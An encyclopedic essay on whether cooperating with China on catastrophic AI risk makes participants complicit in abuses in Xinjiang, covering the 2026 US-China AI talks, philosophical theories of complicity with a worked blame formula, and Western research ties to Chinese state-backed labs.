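# Complicity objections to cooperating with abusive governments on catastrophic risk

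## What is the complicity objection, and what cooperation is it aimed at?

Complicity is blameworthy involvement in a wrong that someone else commits. The complicity objection holds that anyone who cooperates with a persecuting government becomes implicated in its abuses, whatever the cooperation is for. A persecuting government is one that represses people on a large scale through surveillance, arbitrary detention or attacks on a group. Critics have raised the objection against aid agencies, police forces and scientists. Today they aim it mainly at cooperation between Western participants and China on the risks of advanced AI. Some researchers consider those risks existential, meaning that they could end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Supporters of cooperation reply that no agreement about a danger of that size can work without the governments that matter most, including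 China's.

### The Sanders panel

On 29 April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a discussion with four guests on Capitol Hill about whether AI could wipe out humanity. Two were Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal. The other two, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, joined from China. Xue is a dean at Tsinghua University and heads its institute for the international governance of AI. Zeng is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance.

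In the transcript published with Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*, Sanders asked whether the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton was exaggerating when he put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 20 percent. Zeng sided with those who are worried. He said nobody has scientific evidence that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) can be kept from causing a catastrophe, or a practical method for preventing one. He later cited Kurt Gödel's and Alan Turing's results on the limits of formal systems to suggest that a provably safe AI may be impossible, in which case researchers can only make AI as safe as they can. Xue considered the international response fragmented and too weak. He blamed uncertainty about the risks, regulation that moves more slowly than the technology, and rivalry between the major powers. He called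 the idea of a US-China AI race an "inaccurate narrative" and asked for "safe zones" where scientists from both countries could develop safety standards and technical protocols together.

Critics attacked the invitation before anyone spoke. Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) named Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen among them. Bessent wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any country but the United States set the global standard. Pekingnology recounted that Fox News described Sanders as "cozying up to Chinese AI governance officials" and that a Washington Post editorial called his idea of cooperation a dangerous fantasy. Sanders answered that if President Trump could sit down with President Xi, leading American and Chinese scientists could sit down together too.

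Fox called the two guests officials, while the Post called them academics. The difference matters because the complicity objection concerns cooperation with a government. Neither man spoke as a minister, but Xue said both had worked on the committee that drew up China's governance principles for AI, and he gave the panel a broadly favourable description of China's regulatory system. An objector can reasonably say that talking to them is at least a step towards talking to the state. The size of that step is debatable, and a panel discussion is a much more limited form of cooperation than an agreement between governments.

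### The official talks

Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* presented the panel as Sanders' break with the race framing that dominates both parties. Yet the administration soon agreed with Beijing, at their May summit there, to launch a new round of talks on AI safety, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Former officials defended the plan by arguing that the talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities.

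The first session took place in September, during a round of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), called it the two countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism. Biden administration officials had met Chinese counterparts about AI in Geneva in May 2024, outside that mechanism. Bessent, who had been critical in April, led the American side. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and said the United States had proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that bear on national security. Trump meanwhile wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that the Justice Department was a sufficient guardrail.

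Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and on 25 and 26 September both governments announced that they would set up a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com staff, 2026) prints the two texts, which match closely. The White House wrote "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and promised the next exchange "by November", while the Chinese State Council wrote "AI" and "in November".

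Many details of the channel were still unsettled. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using it. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported the same gap and added that the public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert. Bessent expected the November talks to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary listed neither. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a preview by Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social-media account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed possible topics for the meeting. These included a shared grading of AI risks, which would define a severe loss of control,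 and rules on which incidents each side must report, how fast, and with what information. It also called for other countries to have more of a voice.

It is unclear whether that November exchange took place. On 17 November the governments had not yet announced a date. A week later, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary on what the two sides should discuss next, still listed the meeting as due that month. Neither government appears to have published an account of a session by early December, so the exchange has no known results.

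Trump and Xi discussed AI at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November. Officials had been discussing since October whether to make AI cooperation one of the meeting's results, according to The Star's *US and China race to shape AI agenda ahead of Xi-Trump talks* (2026). Afterwards, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved, according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI that always remains under human control, but the article doesn't mention a military pledge. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge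 of military AI*, observed that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work. Trump also repeated in Shenzhen his opposition to global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

The disputed cooperation is modest so far. It consists of a dialogue that has met at least once, a channel without agreed thresholds, and a military understanding known mainly from one side's description. The proposals go further. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, suggested starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, and in Xue's safe zones scientists would jointly develop standards and technology. Someone with little objection to the existing cooperation may still object to much of what is proposed.

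### The accusations against Beijing

The gravest accusations concern Xinjiang, the north-western region where most of China's Uyghurs and several other mainly Muslim peoples live. In August 2022 the UN human rights office published its *Assessment of human rights concerns in the Xinjiang Uyghur Autonomous Region*, which drew on official Chinese documents and interviews with 40 people who had first-hand knowledge. The office concluded that the authorities had committed serious human rights violations under their policies against terrorism and extremism. It found that, from at least 2017 to 2019, they had arbitrarily detained people on a large scale in what the government called vocational education and training centres. It judged allegations of torture, ill-treatment and individual cases of sexual violence credible. It also described intrusive surveillance, restrictions on religious life and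 coercive birth control, and warned that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity. In August 2024 its spokesperson Ravina Shamdasani said that many of the problematic laws and policies remained in place, and that poor access to information and fear of reprisals made the situation hard to follow. The Chinese government rejected the assessment as disinformation spread by anti-China forces. It maintains that the centres taught job skills, kept people away from extremism and had released all their trainees by the end of 2019.

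### The objection as an argument

Set out in steps, the complicity objection is this:

1. The government commits grave wrongs.
2. Cooperating with that government contributes to the wrongs, legitimises the government that commits them, or requires silence about them.
3. To do any of these things knowingly is to be complicit in the wrongs.
4. Therefore one should not cooperate.

Arbitrary detention on the scale that the UN office described would be enough to support the first step, even if some other allegations about Xinjiang were false. Few people outside the Chinese government and its allies now base their reply on denying that it happened.

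Most of the factual dispute is about the second step. That step offers several alternatives, and the objection needs only one of them to hold, so a defender of cooperation has to answer them all. The case for the first alternative, contribution, is stronger when cooperation involves sharing methods than when it involves only warnings. A warning that an AI model has escaped its operators' control gives a police force nothing obvious to use. Joint technical work might give it something useful, and critics point to research ties between AI laboratories and surveillance.

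Cooperation can legitimate a government, meaning make it appear more acceptable or entitled to rule, without any transfer of technology. There is some evidence that Beijing values the talks partly for this reason. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) reports that a journalist asked the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun whether the dialogue was a sufficient framework for governing AI worldwide. Guo replied that China plays a constructive and responsible part in that work, and tied the dialogue to a relationship with Washington based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Roytburg also thought that Xi's language about human control allowed Beijing to present itself as the responsible party on AI. This doesn't mean that others believe Beijing or forgive its abuses in Xinjiang.

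The evidence for silence is weaker. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting covers trade, narcotics, the repatriation of migrants, online fraud, AI and Taiwan, but doesn't mention Xinjiang or human rights. Chinese state media would be expected to leave those subjects out whatever Trump had said. Even if Trump did stay silent about them, nobody has shown that the AI talks were the reason. The objection depends on that link, because it claims that participants stay silent to avoid losing the cooperation.

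The third step is a claim in moral philosophy. Participants can hardly plead ignorance, since the UN assessment is public, but knowledge may not be enough to make them complicit. A postal worker who knows that a persecuting government also uses the mail does not obviously share in the persecution. Anyone who proposes a theory of complicity has to explain why he doesn't or accept that he does.

To get from the third step ("this would make one complicit") to the conclusion ("one should not do it"), the objector also needs the premise that complicity in a grave wrong is always a decisive reason against acting. Whether someone accepts that premise depends a good deal on their moral theory. Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best expected outcome, so they would weigh any help or comfort given to a persecuting government against the lives that cooperation might save.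 Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce a better outcome. A deontologist may count taking part in persecution as one of those acts, and so refuse to cooperate even where refusing makes a catastrophe more likely.

Many positions fall between these. A deontologist can think that a dialogue about AI incidents is too remote from the camps to count as taking part in the abuse, and a consequentialist can conclude that the talks do more harm than good. A moral theory determines what would count as an answer, but people still have to establish the facts.

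### Moral and strategic objections

Little of the hostility to the Sanders panel took this form. Bessent complained about who sets the standard. Other common objections to working with China on AI are that Beijing will not keep its promises, or that its researchers will carry American technology home. These are strategic objections about how cooperation might harm the United States or its allies, whereas the complicity objection concerns what the participants do to the victims of the Chinese state.

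The complicity objection is independent of the strategic objections. If Beijing honoured every commitment, stole nothing and accepted American standards in full, the strategic objections would vanish, but the complicity objection would remain because the detentions in Xinjiang would be just as wrong. If the rival power were instead a liberal democracy with a clean human rights record and a habit of industrial espionage, there would be no grounds for a complicity objection, though worries about theft would be just as strong.

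The two kinds of objection overlap in practice. Axios noted that Americans often describe the race as a contest over whether an authoritarian regime or a democratic one ends up with the technology. That is a moral concern, but it is about who will hold power later, and someone could share it without thinking that meeting Chinese scientists makes anyone complicit. The usual defences of cooperation don't answer the complicity objection. The former officials in Chow's report argued that dialogue serves American security, but if they are right, that answers only the strategic critics. Sanders's reply also falls short, because an objector who thinks that scientists should stay away from representatives of a persecuting government can say the same of presidents.

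A similar dispute arose in 2023, when Britain invited China to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Liz Truss, the former prime minister, urged her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw the invitation, arguing that Beijing sees AI as a means of state control and a tool of national security. Her point about state control sounds like the complicity objection and refers to the same repression, but she used it mainly as a strategic reason to doubt that Beijing could be a partner in making rules. Sunak replied that no serious strategy for AI could leave out the world's leading AI powers. China sent a vice minister, Wu Zhaohui, and signed the summit's declaration.

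Rights advocates come closer to making the complicity objection itself. Yaqiu Wang, who has long researched human rights in China, has pressed the point about legitimation. Advocates who argue as she does think the people the Chinese government persecutes have the most to lose from the cooperation.

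## What makes someone complicit in another's wrongdoing?

Most writers on complicity distinguish the principal wrongdoer, who commits the wrong, from an accomplice, who is connected to it through the principal. They agree that acquaintance with the principal isn't enough, since living next door to a burglar doesn't make someone an accomplice to burglary. But they disagree about what an accomplice must do and what she must know or intend. As a result, someone who joins a dialogue on AI with Chinese officials, knowing about the abuses in Xinjiang but wanting no part in them, is complicit on some accounts and not on others.

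### Making a difference

On causal accounts, an accomplice must make a difference to the wrong. The legal philosopher John Gardner defended a strict form of this view, and Boult's *Epistemic Complicity* explains Gardner's reasoning with the example of a promise. Only the person who made a promise can keep or break it, but other people can help or hinder them. Someone who hinders them may also have to answer for the broken promise, though not as the person who broke it.

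Sanford Kadish, a scholar of criminal law, pointed out that some actions are "nonproxyable", meaning that nobody can do them through someone else. A person can't eat or go for a run by getting another person to do it. Gardner thought the same was true of serious wrongs such as killing and torture. A client who hires a hitman brings about a death, but the hitman is the killer. Similarly, a foreign adviser who helps a police force find people does not detain anyone. If the adviser is complicit, it is because the advice made some difference to what the police did.

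Kadish's own account demands less. He argued that criminal law needs a doctrine of complicity because lawyers do not treat one person's free choice as something another person caused. A friend who lends a burglar a crowbar does not cause the burglary, because the burglar's decision comes in between. Courts instead hold the friend liable for intentionally helping. The prosecution must show that the crowbar could have contributed to the burglary, but not that the burglary would have failed without it.

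Superfluous help is a hard case for the view that complicity requires making a real difference to the wrong. In *Causeless complicity*, the Berkeley legal philosopher Christopher Kutz (2007) imagines someone who gives a burglar spare tools in case the burglar's own tools break. If they don't break, the helper still looks like an accomplice, even though the burglary may have gone exactly as it would have without the spares. Gardner would have called this failed help, perhaps wrongful but not complicity, unless having the spares encouraged the burglar. When help does contribute to the wrong, he thought the helper could not cancel out that contribution by pointing to what would have happened otherwise, just as an arms dealer cannot excuse a sale merely by saying that a competitor would have made it.

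Kutz's paper examines the real case of American government lawyers who, after the attacks of September 2001, wrote memos arguing that the laws against torture did not protect large categories of detainees. Kutz thought that many of the abuses would probably have happened even if the lawyers had refused, and that some memos may have been written after the interrogations they excused. He still considered the lawyers tainted by the torture. He concluded that an accomplice must have done something that could have made a difference, whether or not it did.

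Gardner's standard seems better for judging cooperation between governments. Under it, the lawyers are complicit only if their memoranda actually helped or encouraged the people responsible for the abuses. The lawyers can be complicit even if the abuses would have happened anyway. Likewise, joining AI talks would be complicity in the persecution only if the talks actually helped or encouraged it. Someone deciding whether to join can't know this in advance, but she can ask whether the talks could have that effect.

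### Taking part

Kutz gives his positive account in his book *Complicity* (2000), whose best-known example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in February 1945. According to *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, a report of a talk on the book, 1,000 planes carrying 8,000 crewmen started a firestorm that probably killed 35,000 civilians. (Historians now usually put the toll at up to 25,000.) If 999 planes had flown, just as many people would have died. So no individual crewman made a difference, and if accountability requires making a difference, none of them is accountable.

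Kutz rejects that conclusion. Under his Complicity Principle, people are accountable for what others do when they intentionally take part in it, regardless of what difference they make. The crewman is connected to the firestorm by a "participatory intention", an intention to do his part in something that a group does together. Kutz's chapter *Complicitous Accountability* (online 2010) makes this intention the threshold for some form of accountability. The report of the talk suggests that the crewmen owe regret, self-scrutiny and perhaps active support for peace with post-war Germany, but it does not take their intention to justify a charge of homicide.

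The Dresden example may not show that complicity is possible without causation. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin (2013) observe that in an ordinary raid each crew's bombs usually kill some people whom no other bombs would have killed. In a firestorm, one crew's bombs may make no difference, but they would have if enough of the other planes had failed to arrive. They call such an act "potentially essential". They add that the crews' actions, taken together, could be said to constitute the firebombing, which would make the crewmen joint wrongdoers rather than accomplices.

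Jensen (2020) argues that Kutz's theory is meant to implicate people without relying on causation but does not do so to any serious extent. By 2007 Kutz accepted that an accomplice's act must at least be a potential cause of the wrong. On that point he differs little from Kadish, or from Lepora and Goodin.

The Complicity Principle is still distinctive in requiring participation, so applying it means deciding which project someone has joined. The report of Kutz's talk discusses whether a journalist travelling with a military unit belongs to the group that kills a civilian. Similarly, an American scientist on a US-China technical committee on AI intends to do her part in the committee's work, which doesn't include detaining anyone. An objector might describe the project more broadly, as helping the Chinese state to develop AI, some of which its police will use. The Complicity Principle doesn't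 determine how broadly to describe a project, but it does make the scientist's own intentions central, and she probably intends only the committee's work.

### Intending the wrong or only knowing about it

Criminal lawyers have long argued about whether an accomplice must want to help with the crime or need only know that she is helping. In *People v. Beeman* (1984), there was evidence that the defendant had told two men about the layout and contents of his sister-in-law's home, knowing that they planned to burgle it. The trial judge told the jury that knowledge was enough to convict. The California Supreme Court reversed the conviction, holding that an accomplice must also intend to commit, encourage or facilitate the crime. *Reckless Complicity* (Kadish, 1997) found that English courts were more willing to accept knowledge alone.

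Kadish gave several reasons why lawyers might insist on intention. Requiring it ensures that the accomplice is as culpable as the crime requires. It also lets people go about lawful business without worrying that someone else might use their actions to commit a crime. But he thought the main reason for the requirement was an individualist ethic in which nobody is normally responsible for what another person does, and he considered that ethic open to question.

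The worry about lawful business also applies to relations between states. If knowing about the wrongdoing is enough for complicity, almost anyone who deals with the Chinese government, even on postal services or influenza, may be complicit. Requiring an intent to further the wrongdoing is also unattractive, because it would clear a supplier who sells cameras to a detention camp purely for the money.

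Catholic moral theologians avoid both by distinguishing formal from material cooperation. In Alphonsus Liguori's eighteenth-century version, formal cooperation means sharing the wrongdoer's bad will, and it is always wrong. Material cooperation means helping with the act without sharing that will. It can be permissible if what the helper does is not wrong in itself and she has a good enough reason. She needs a stronger reason the worse the wrong is and the closer her help comes to it. A locksmith who teaches an evening class cooperates only remotely with a burglar among the pupils, but one who opens the victim's door for the burglar is so close to the crime that many theologians would forbid it whatever the motive.

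On this view, an official who exchanges warnings about AI accidents with a persecuting government cooperates materially and usually remotely. The camera supplier also cooperates materially if it is indifferent to what happens in the camp, but its help is close to the wrong and profit is a poor reason for giving it. The distinction is less useful when someone's aim is disputed. A negotiator who agrees to keep quiet about detentions may say the only aim is to keep the talks going. A critic can reply that the negotiator has adopted the government's aim of hiding the detentions.

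### Knowing contribution

*On Complicity and Compromise by Chiara Lepora and Robert E. Goodin*, a review in *Ethics & International Affairs*, describes the incident that led Lepora, a doctor with Médecins Sans Frontières, and Goodin, a philosopher, to write the book. After Lepora gave a medical information session in a poor, war-torn country, a young soldier asked her whether he should use condoms when committing rape. She said yes. She did not share his purposes, but she wondered whether her answer had made her complicit in what he might do.

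Lepora and Goodin set the minimum for complicity at knowing contribution. A person is complicit when all of these conditions hold:

- Her contribution is neither involuntary nor accidental.
- She knows, or could and should have known, that she is contributing.
- She knows, or could and should have known, that the act she contributes to is wrong.

A person can be complicit in a wrong without joining in it or wanting it to succeed. Lepora and Goodin criticise Kutz for failing to distinguish participation from contribution. A householder who gives money to a Boy Scout at the door, for example, contributes to the troop's project without joining the troop. If someone signs a cheque knowing that the recipient will spend it on weapons and kill people, Lepora and Goodin think she has the intention complicity requires, even though she intends only to sign the cheque.

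They deliberately set a low threshold for complicity. Someone who meets it has "a case to answer" but may have a good answer. She is blameworthy *pro tanto*, meaning that her complicity counts against what she did but other considerations may outweigh it. In *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, Stanbury, Kerridge and colleagues (2024) apply this standard to a doctor at a fertility clinic that promotes treatments with little or no evidence behind them. They argue that a doctor who knowingly provides these treatments is complicit, but that whether the doctor is to blame all things considered depends on how the doctor responds to the situation.

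By the same standard, a postal worker who carries a mailbag knowing that it contains detention orders is complicit, if only slightly. It is harder to call postal workers complicit if they know only that the police use the post, like everyone else.

Lepora and Goodin's *On complicity and compromise: a précis*, in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, distinguishes complicity from other kinds of involvement in wrongdoing. People who literally cooperate in a wrong are principals, and each bears full responsibility for it. (This is a narrower sense of "cooperate" than the one in which governments cooperate on AI.) At the other extreme, some involvement has no causal effect. Pardoning a wrong that is wholly past may be an example, and so may some cases of deliberately overlooking a wrong. Such behaviour can still be objectionable, but Lepora and Goodin don't count it as complicity.

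### Measuring the contribution

Much of the book is about how to grade a contribution, and the most mathematical measure in it is centrality. Suppose that a wrong could come about in *N* ways and that the helper's act is necessary in *M* of them. Lepora and Goodin weight each way by its probability:

centrality = combined probability of the *M* ways ÷ combined probability of all *N* ways

In a hypothetical case, the police will identify a wanted person through an informer (probability 0.5), with their existing software (0.3) or with a new method that a researcher has shared (0.2). The method is necessary only in the last of these scenarios, so its centrality is 0.2. It stays at 0.2 even if the police end up using the informer, because Lepora and Goodin judge an act by what someone could reasonably have expected beforehand. They also consider the size of the contribution.

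A contribution weighs less when the wrong still depends on many other choices and chance events, and more when nobody can reverse the contribution. Timing also matters, because forgiving a finished wrong may have no effect, but condoning one episode in a continuing practice can help sustain the practice. This matters for Xinjiang, where the UN human rights office said in 2024 that many of the problematic laws and policies remained in place.

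How much a helper contributes also depends on their role in the plan. Some helpers design the plan, while others only follow it. Of those who follow it, some watch the others and adjust their own part to make the plan succeed, while some do only what they agreed to do. Other things being equal, a scientist who helps to design a surveillance programme therefore contributes more than a technician who meets a fixed specification for it.

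### The formula

Lepora and Goodin first state their theory in a general form. How far someone is to blame for an act of complicity depends on how bad the principal's wrong is, how responsible the helper is for contributing, how much she contributes, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, sets out the explicit version:

blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

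Responsibility depends on whether the helper acted voluntarily and whether she knew, or was at fault for not knowing, that she was contributing and that the principal's act was wrong. If any of these conditions is not met, her responsibility is zero, and so is her blame, because responsibility appears in both terms. For example, a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint is not to blame for the robbery.

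Badness measures how bad the wrong is, not how much the wrongdoer is to blame. Lepora and Goodin give the example of Sam, who threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman. Jim kills her. The killing is a worse act than the threat, but Sam is more to blame because Jim acted under duress and Sam did not. If the formula used the blame of the principal wrongdoer, Jim, instead of the badness of the killing, Jim's excuse would also reduce Sam's guilt, which would be absurd.

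Shared purpose covers how much the helper's aims overlap with the wrongdoer's, how strongly she holds them, and whether they guide what she does. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose makes her more blameworthy, but she can be blameworthy without it.

Three imaginary people show how the formula works. The numbers are invented, and every factor runs from 0 to 1. The principal wrong in each case is mass arbitrary detention, with a badness of 0.9.

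The first person is an American official who staffs a hotline for AI incidents. She does so freely and knows about the detentions, so her responsibility is 0.9. No detention depends on the hotline, but an objector could say the hotline makes Beijing look slightly more respectable, so her contribution is 0.01 rather than 0. She shares no purpose with the police.

In the next example, a researcher shares a method for making AI systems more reliable, and the police use it to improve face recognition. He didn't intend this but could and should have foreseen it, so his responsibility is 0.6. His contribution is 0.2, as in the centrality example. In a similar case in the book's summary, someone who develops a better face-recognition algorithm contributes to the harm but may not be blameworthy. The summary treats consultants who customise and install a biometric database for an oppressive regime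 much more severely, as joint wrongdoers.

The last person is a negotiator who agrees not to mention the detentions so that AI talks can continue. He acts freely and with full knowledge, so his responsibility is 1. Many other people are still speaking about Xinjiang, so his silence scores only 0.05 for contribution. His shared purpose is debatable and scores 0.1, because he doesn't want anyone detained, but he and the government now both want to keep the subject out of the talks.

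| Person | Responsibility | Badness | Contribution | Shared purpose | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline official | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.008 |
| Researcher | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.108 |
| Negotiator | 1 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.145 |

The official's score is tiny, as most people would expect. The negotiator's is the highest, but more than two-thirds of it comes from the 0.1 for shared purpose. Someone who thinks the negotiator merely tolerates the silence would enter zero for shared purpose, and the negotiator's score would drop to 0.045, less than half the researcher's. So how the negotiator compares with the researcher depends mainly on how one describes the negotiator's aims, which the Catholic distinction also left in dispute.

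### Does the formula work?

The theory's scales have no natural units, so badness could as easily run from 0 to 10 as from 0 to 1. With the longer scale and a score of 9 for the detentions, the researcher's blame becomes 1.08 and the negotiator's 0.55. The researcher is now more to blame than the negotiator, although only the scale has changed.

An open-ended scale for badness causes a different problem. If a burglary scores 1, mass detention could reasonably score 10,000. The hotline official's blame is then 0.9 × 10,000 × 0.01, or 90. A burglar's lookout who is fully responsible, contributes 0.8 and wholly shares the burglar's purpose scores 1.8. Hardly anyone would accept that the official is 50 times as blameworthy as the lookout.

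The scores also depend on how one describes the wrong. The whole campaign in Xinjiang is enormously bad, but the researcher's contribution to it is slight. If the wrong is instead the arrest of one person whom the police could not have found without his method, the badness is lower but his contribution is close to 1.

The shared-purpose term is also flawed, because it leaves out how bad the wrong is. Someone who fully shares a pickpocket's purpose incurs the same extra blame as someone who fully shares the aims of the people running the camps. This is hard to reconcile with Lepora and Goodin's own principle that the badness of contributing to a wrong derives from the badness of the wrong. The term also makes blame jump suddenly. A person who approves of the detentions but contributes nothing is not complicit at all, yet the smallest knowing contribution adds the full term.

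A simple repair is to multiply shared purpose by badness too:

blame = responsibility × badness × (contribution + shared purpose)

On the original scale the three scores become 0.008, 0.108 and 0.135, and changing the units of badness no longer changes their order. Even with this repair, someone still has to judge how much shared purpose is equivalent to how much contribution, because algebra can't settle that.

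These faults would be fatal if the formula were meant to measure blame, but Lepora and Goodin's summary of the book describes the formula as a "decision heuristic". The review in *Ethics & International Affairs* found the framework "a bit clunky" but helpful for thinking through a predicament. The formula is best used as a checklist. Multiplying the factors shows which ones can reduce blame to zero, and adding the terms shows that good intentions don't remove the blame for a knowing contribution. In a disputed case like the negotiator's, the calculated score adds no information beyond the judgments used to produce it.

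### The debate in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*

The three responses to the book that the journal published concentrated on its applications and did not discuss its algebra. The most searching was Henry Shue's *Complicity and torture* (2017). The book applies its theory at length to aid agencies in the Rwandan refugee camps and to doctors who treat prisoners who are being tortured. *Individual Complicity* (Lepora, 2013) says these doctors face a dilemma because treatment may meet a real medical need and also make further torture more likely or more effective. Lepora and Goodin hold that doctors should respect the patient's wish for treatment, even if that makes them complicit.

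Shue accepted that complicity can be right if the person can reasonably expect to lessen the victims' suffering. He doubted that a doctor could expect this under the methods of the American Central Intelligence Agency. These methods are meant to make prisoners regress to a compliant state, so a doctor could not take a prisoner's stated wishes as really his own. They also depend on disorientation, so the authorities would not let a prisoner build a stable relationship with one doctor. Even a doctor who knew what the prisoner needed would not be free to act on it, because the authorities control everything.

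Lepora and Goodin (2016), in *On complicity and compromise: a reply*, granted that tortured prisoners would probably fail the usual tests of decision-making capacity. But a doctor who refused to treat a prisoner for that reason would abandon him and victimise him further. Refusal might even reinforce the torturers' message that he is as helpless as a child, in which case refusing would itself be complicity. The usual substitutes for consent don't help much either, because the doctor can't consult the family or be sure what is in the prisoner's best interests when treatment may prolong the torture.

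This is a good answer on consent, and it shows that refusing to be involved can also contribute to a wrong. It doesn't resolve Shue's point about control, which applies well beyond prisons. Anyone who justifies working with a persecuting government by promising to moderate its behaviour needs enough freedom to do so. The usual reason given for AI cooperation is to prevent a catastrophe, not to improve the treatment of detainees, so it doesn't meet the condition in Shue's version of the argument that involvement should lessen the wrong the victims suffer. People in Xinjiang would benefit from avoiding a global catastrophe, but only as everyone else would.

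The other two responses were less critical. Philippe Calain's *Response to ‘On Complicity and Compromise’* (2017) called the strict definition of complicity, which requires only causation and knowledge, perhaps controversial but convincing. Marks's *The ethics of compromise* (2017) discussed compromise rather than complicity, and warned that secret settlements with companies may conceal serious threats to public health. A negotiator's silence about Xinjiang conceals little, since the UN's findings are public. Marks's warning would matter more if two governments agreed to keep AI incidents secret from the people those incidents endangered.

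### Someone who shares no purpose and contributes little

Someone like the hotline official wants nothing that the police in Xinjiang want, and her work hardly affects them. On Gardner's account, she is complicit only if her work in fact helps or encourages the persecution, which an objector would have to show. Under a criminal-law test of purpose, like the one the California court applied, she would not be complicit even if her work helped the police a little.

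Kutz's account also favours her, because she takes part in running a hotline, not in detaining people, and a small side effect of her work doesn't make her a participant in the detentions. On the same account, a foreign engineer who willingly joined a police surveillance team would deserve severe criticism, even if the engineer made no difference to the team's results. A Catholic moralist would class the official's work as remote material cooperation, which is permissible for a proportionate reason. Preventing a catastrophe is such a reason if the hotline has a realistic chance of helping to do that.

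On Lepora and Goodin's account, which is the most demanding, she is complicit if her work could contribute to the persecution and she knows or should know this. Their account comes closest to the complicity objection's claim that knowingly contributing to a government's wrongs is enough to make someone complicit. But Lepora and Goodin reject the conclusion that she should therefore refuse. In a passage quoted in the review, they write that being complicit "may be the best thing to do in a bad situation". The claim that complicity always rules out cooperation therefore needs other support.

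Stanbury and colleagues do require the hotline official to justify what she is doing. They say that a complicit person owes more than a token moral response. That person might challenge the wrong, reduce their own part in it, or openly state and defend what they are doing while raising their concerns as best they can. The official can do all of this. The negotiator has promised not to mention the detentions, so he can't challenge them in the talks or explain there what he has agreed to overlook.

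## How could work on AI safety end up helping repression?

Lepora and Goodin's formula includes how much someone contributes to persecution, which is largely a question of fact. Cooperation on AI safety could give the Chinese police or censors research they can use, better ways to control what AI models say, or systems for watching people. Critics have documented many research ties but have rarely traced what the police did with the results. Testers have shown that Chinese models censor their answers through techniques that safety researchers also use. The worry about monitoring mostly concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

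### Joint research with Chinese laboratories

In December 2025 the consultancy Strategy Risks published *Shared Labs, Shared Harm*, a study of two state-backed Chinese institutions, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (SAIRI). The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, paid for the research. According to the foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China’s State-Backed AI Labs* (2025), the two institutions have written about 3,000 papers with overseas researchers since 2020.

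NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* (2025) gives a fuller account of the count. NTD is a broadcaster founded by followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, and is strongly hostile to Beijing. The laboratories published 11,000 papers between 2020 and August 2025, so the 3,000 with an overseas co-author were about 27 percent of the total. Fox News reported the 3,000 as papers with Western researchers, but "overseas" is broader and would include a co-author in Singapore. The foundation's announcement doesn't name the database the researchers searched or explain how they matched papers to laboratories.

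The evidence of ties to the security services is better, especially for SAIRI. Lu Jun, a senior scientist from the China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), has directed it since 2020. CETC built the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, the policing system that helped the authorities carry out mass detention in Xinjiang. SAIRI also works with the Ministry of Public Security's Third Research Institute, which NTD describes as responsible for technical surveillance and digital forensics. In 2024 it signed contracts with iFlytek and SenseTime, two companies under American sanctions over Xinjiang. Zhejiang Lab's partners include CETC and six military institutes, and the lab received at least $1.25 billion from the provincial government.

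The study names several Western public funders. SAIRI's papers acknowledge the US National Science Foundation 13 times, the National Institutes of Health three times and the Office of Naval Research once. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, partly funded a 2022 paper with MIT researchers on optical phase-shifting, a technique used in imaging. UK Research and Innovation gave $13 million to a University of Bath programme that listed Zhejiang Lab as an international partner and, according to the Human Rights Foundation, focused on recognising people by their walk. A separate statement by the foundation adds the European Union's Horizon Europe programme to the list. The Chinese laboratories rarely receive these grants themselves, but the study argues that they benefit by working with people who do, and so avoid the checks that a direct grant would trigger.

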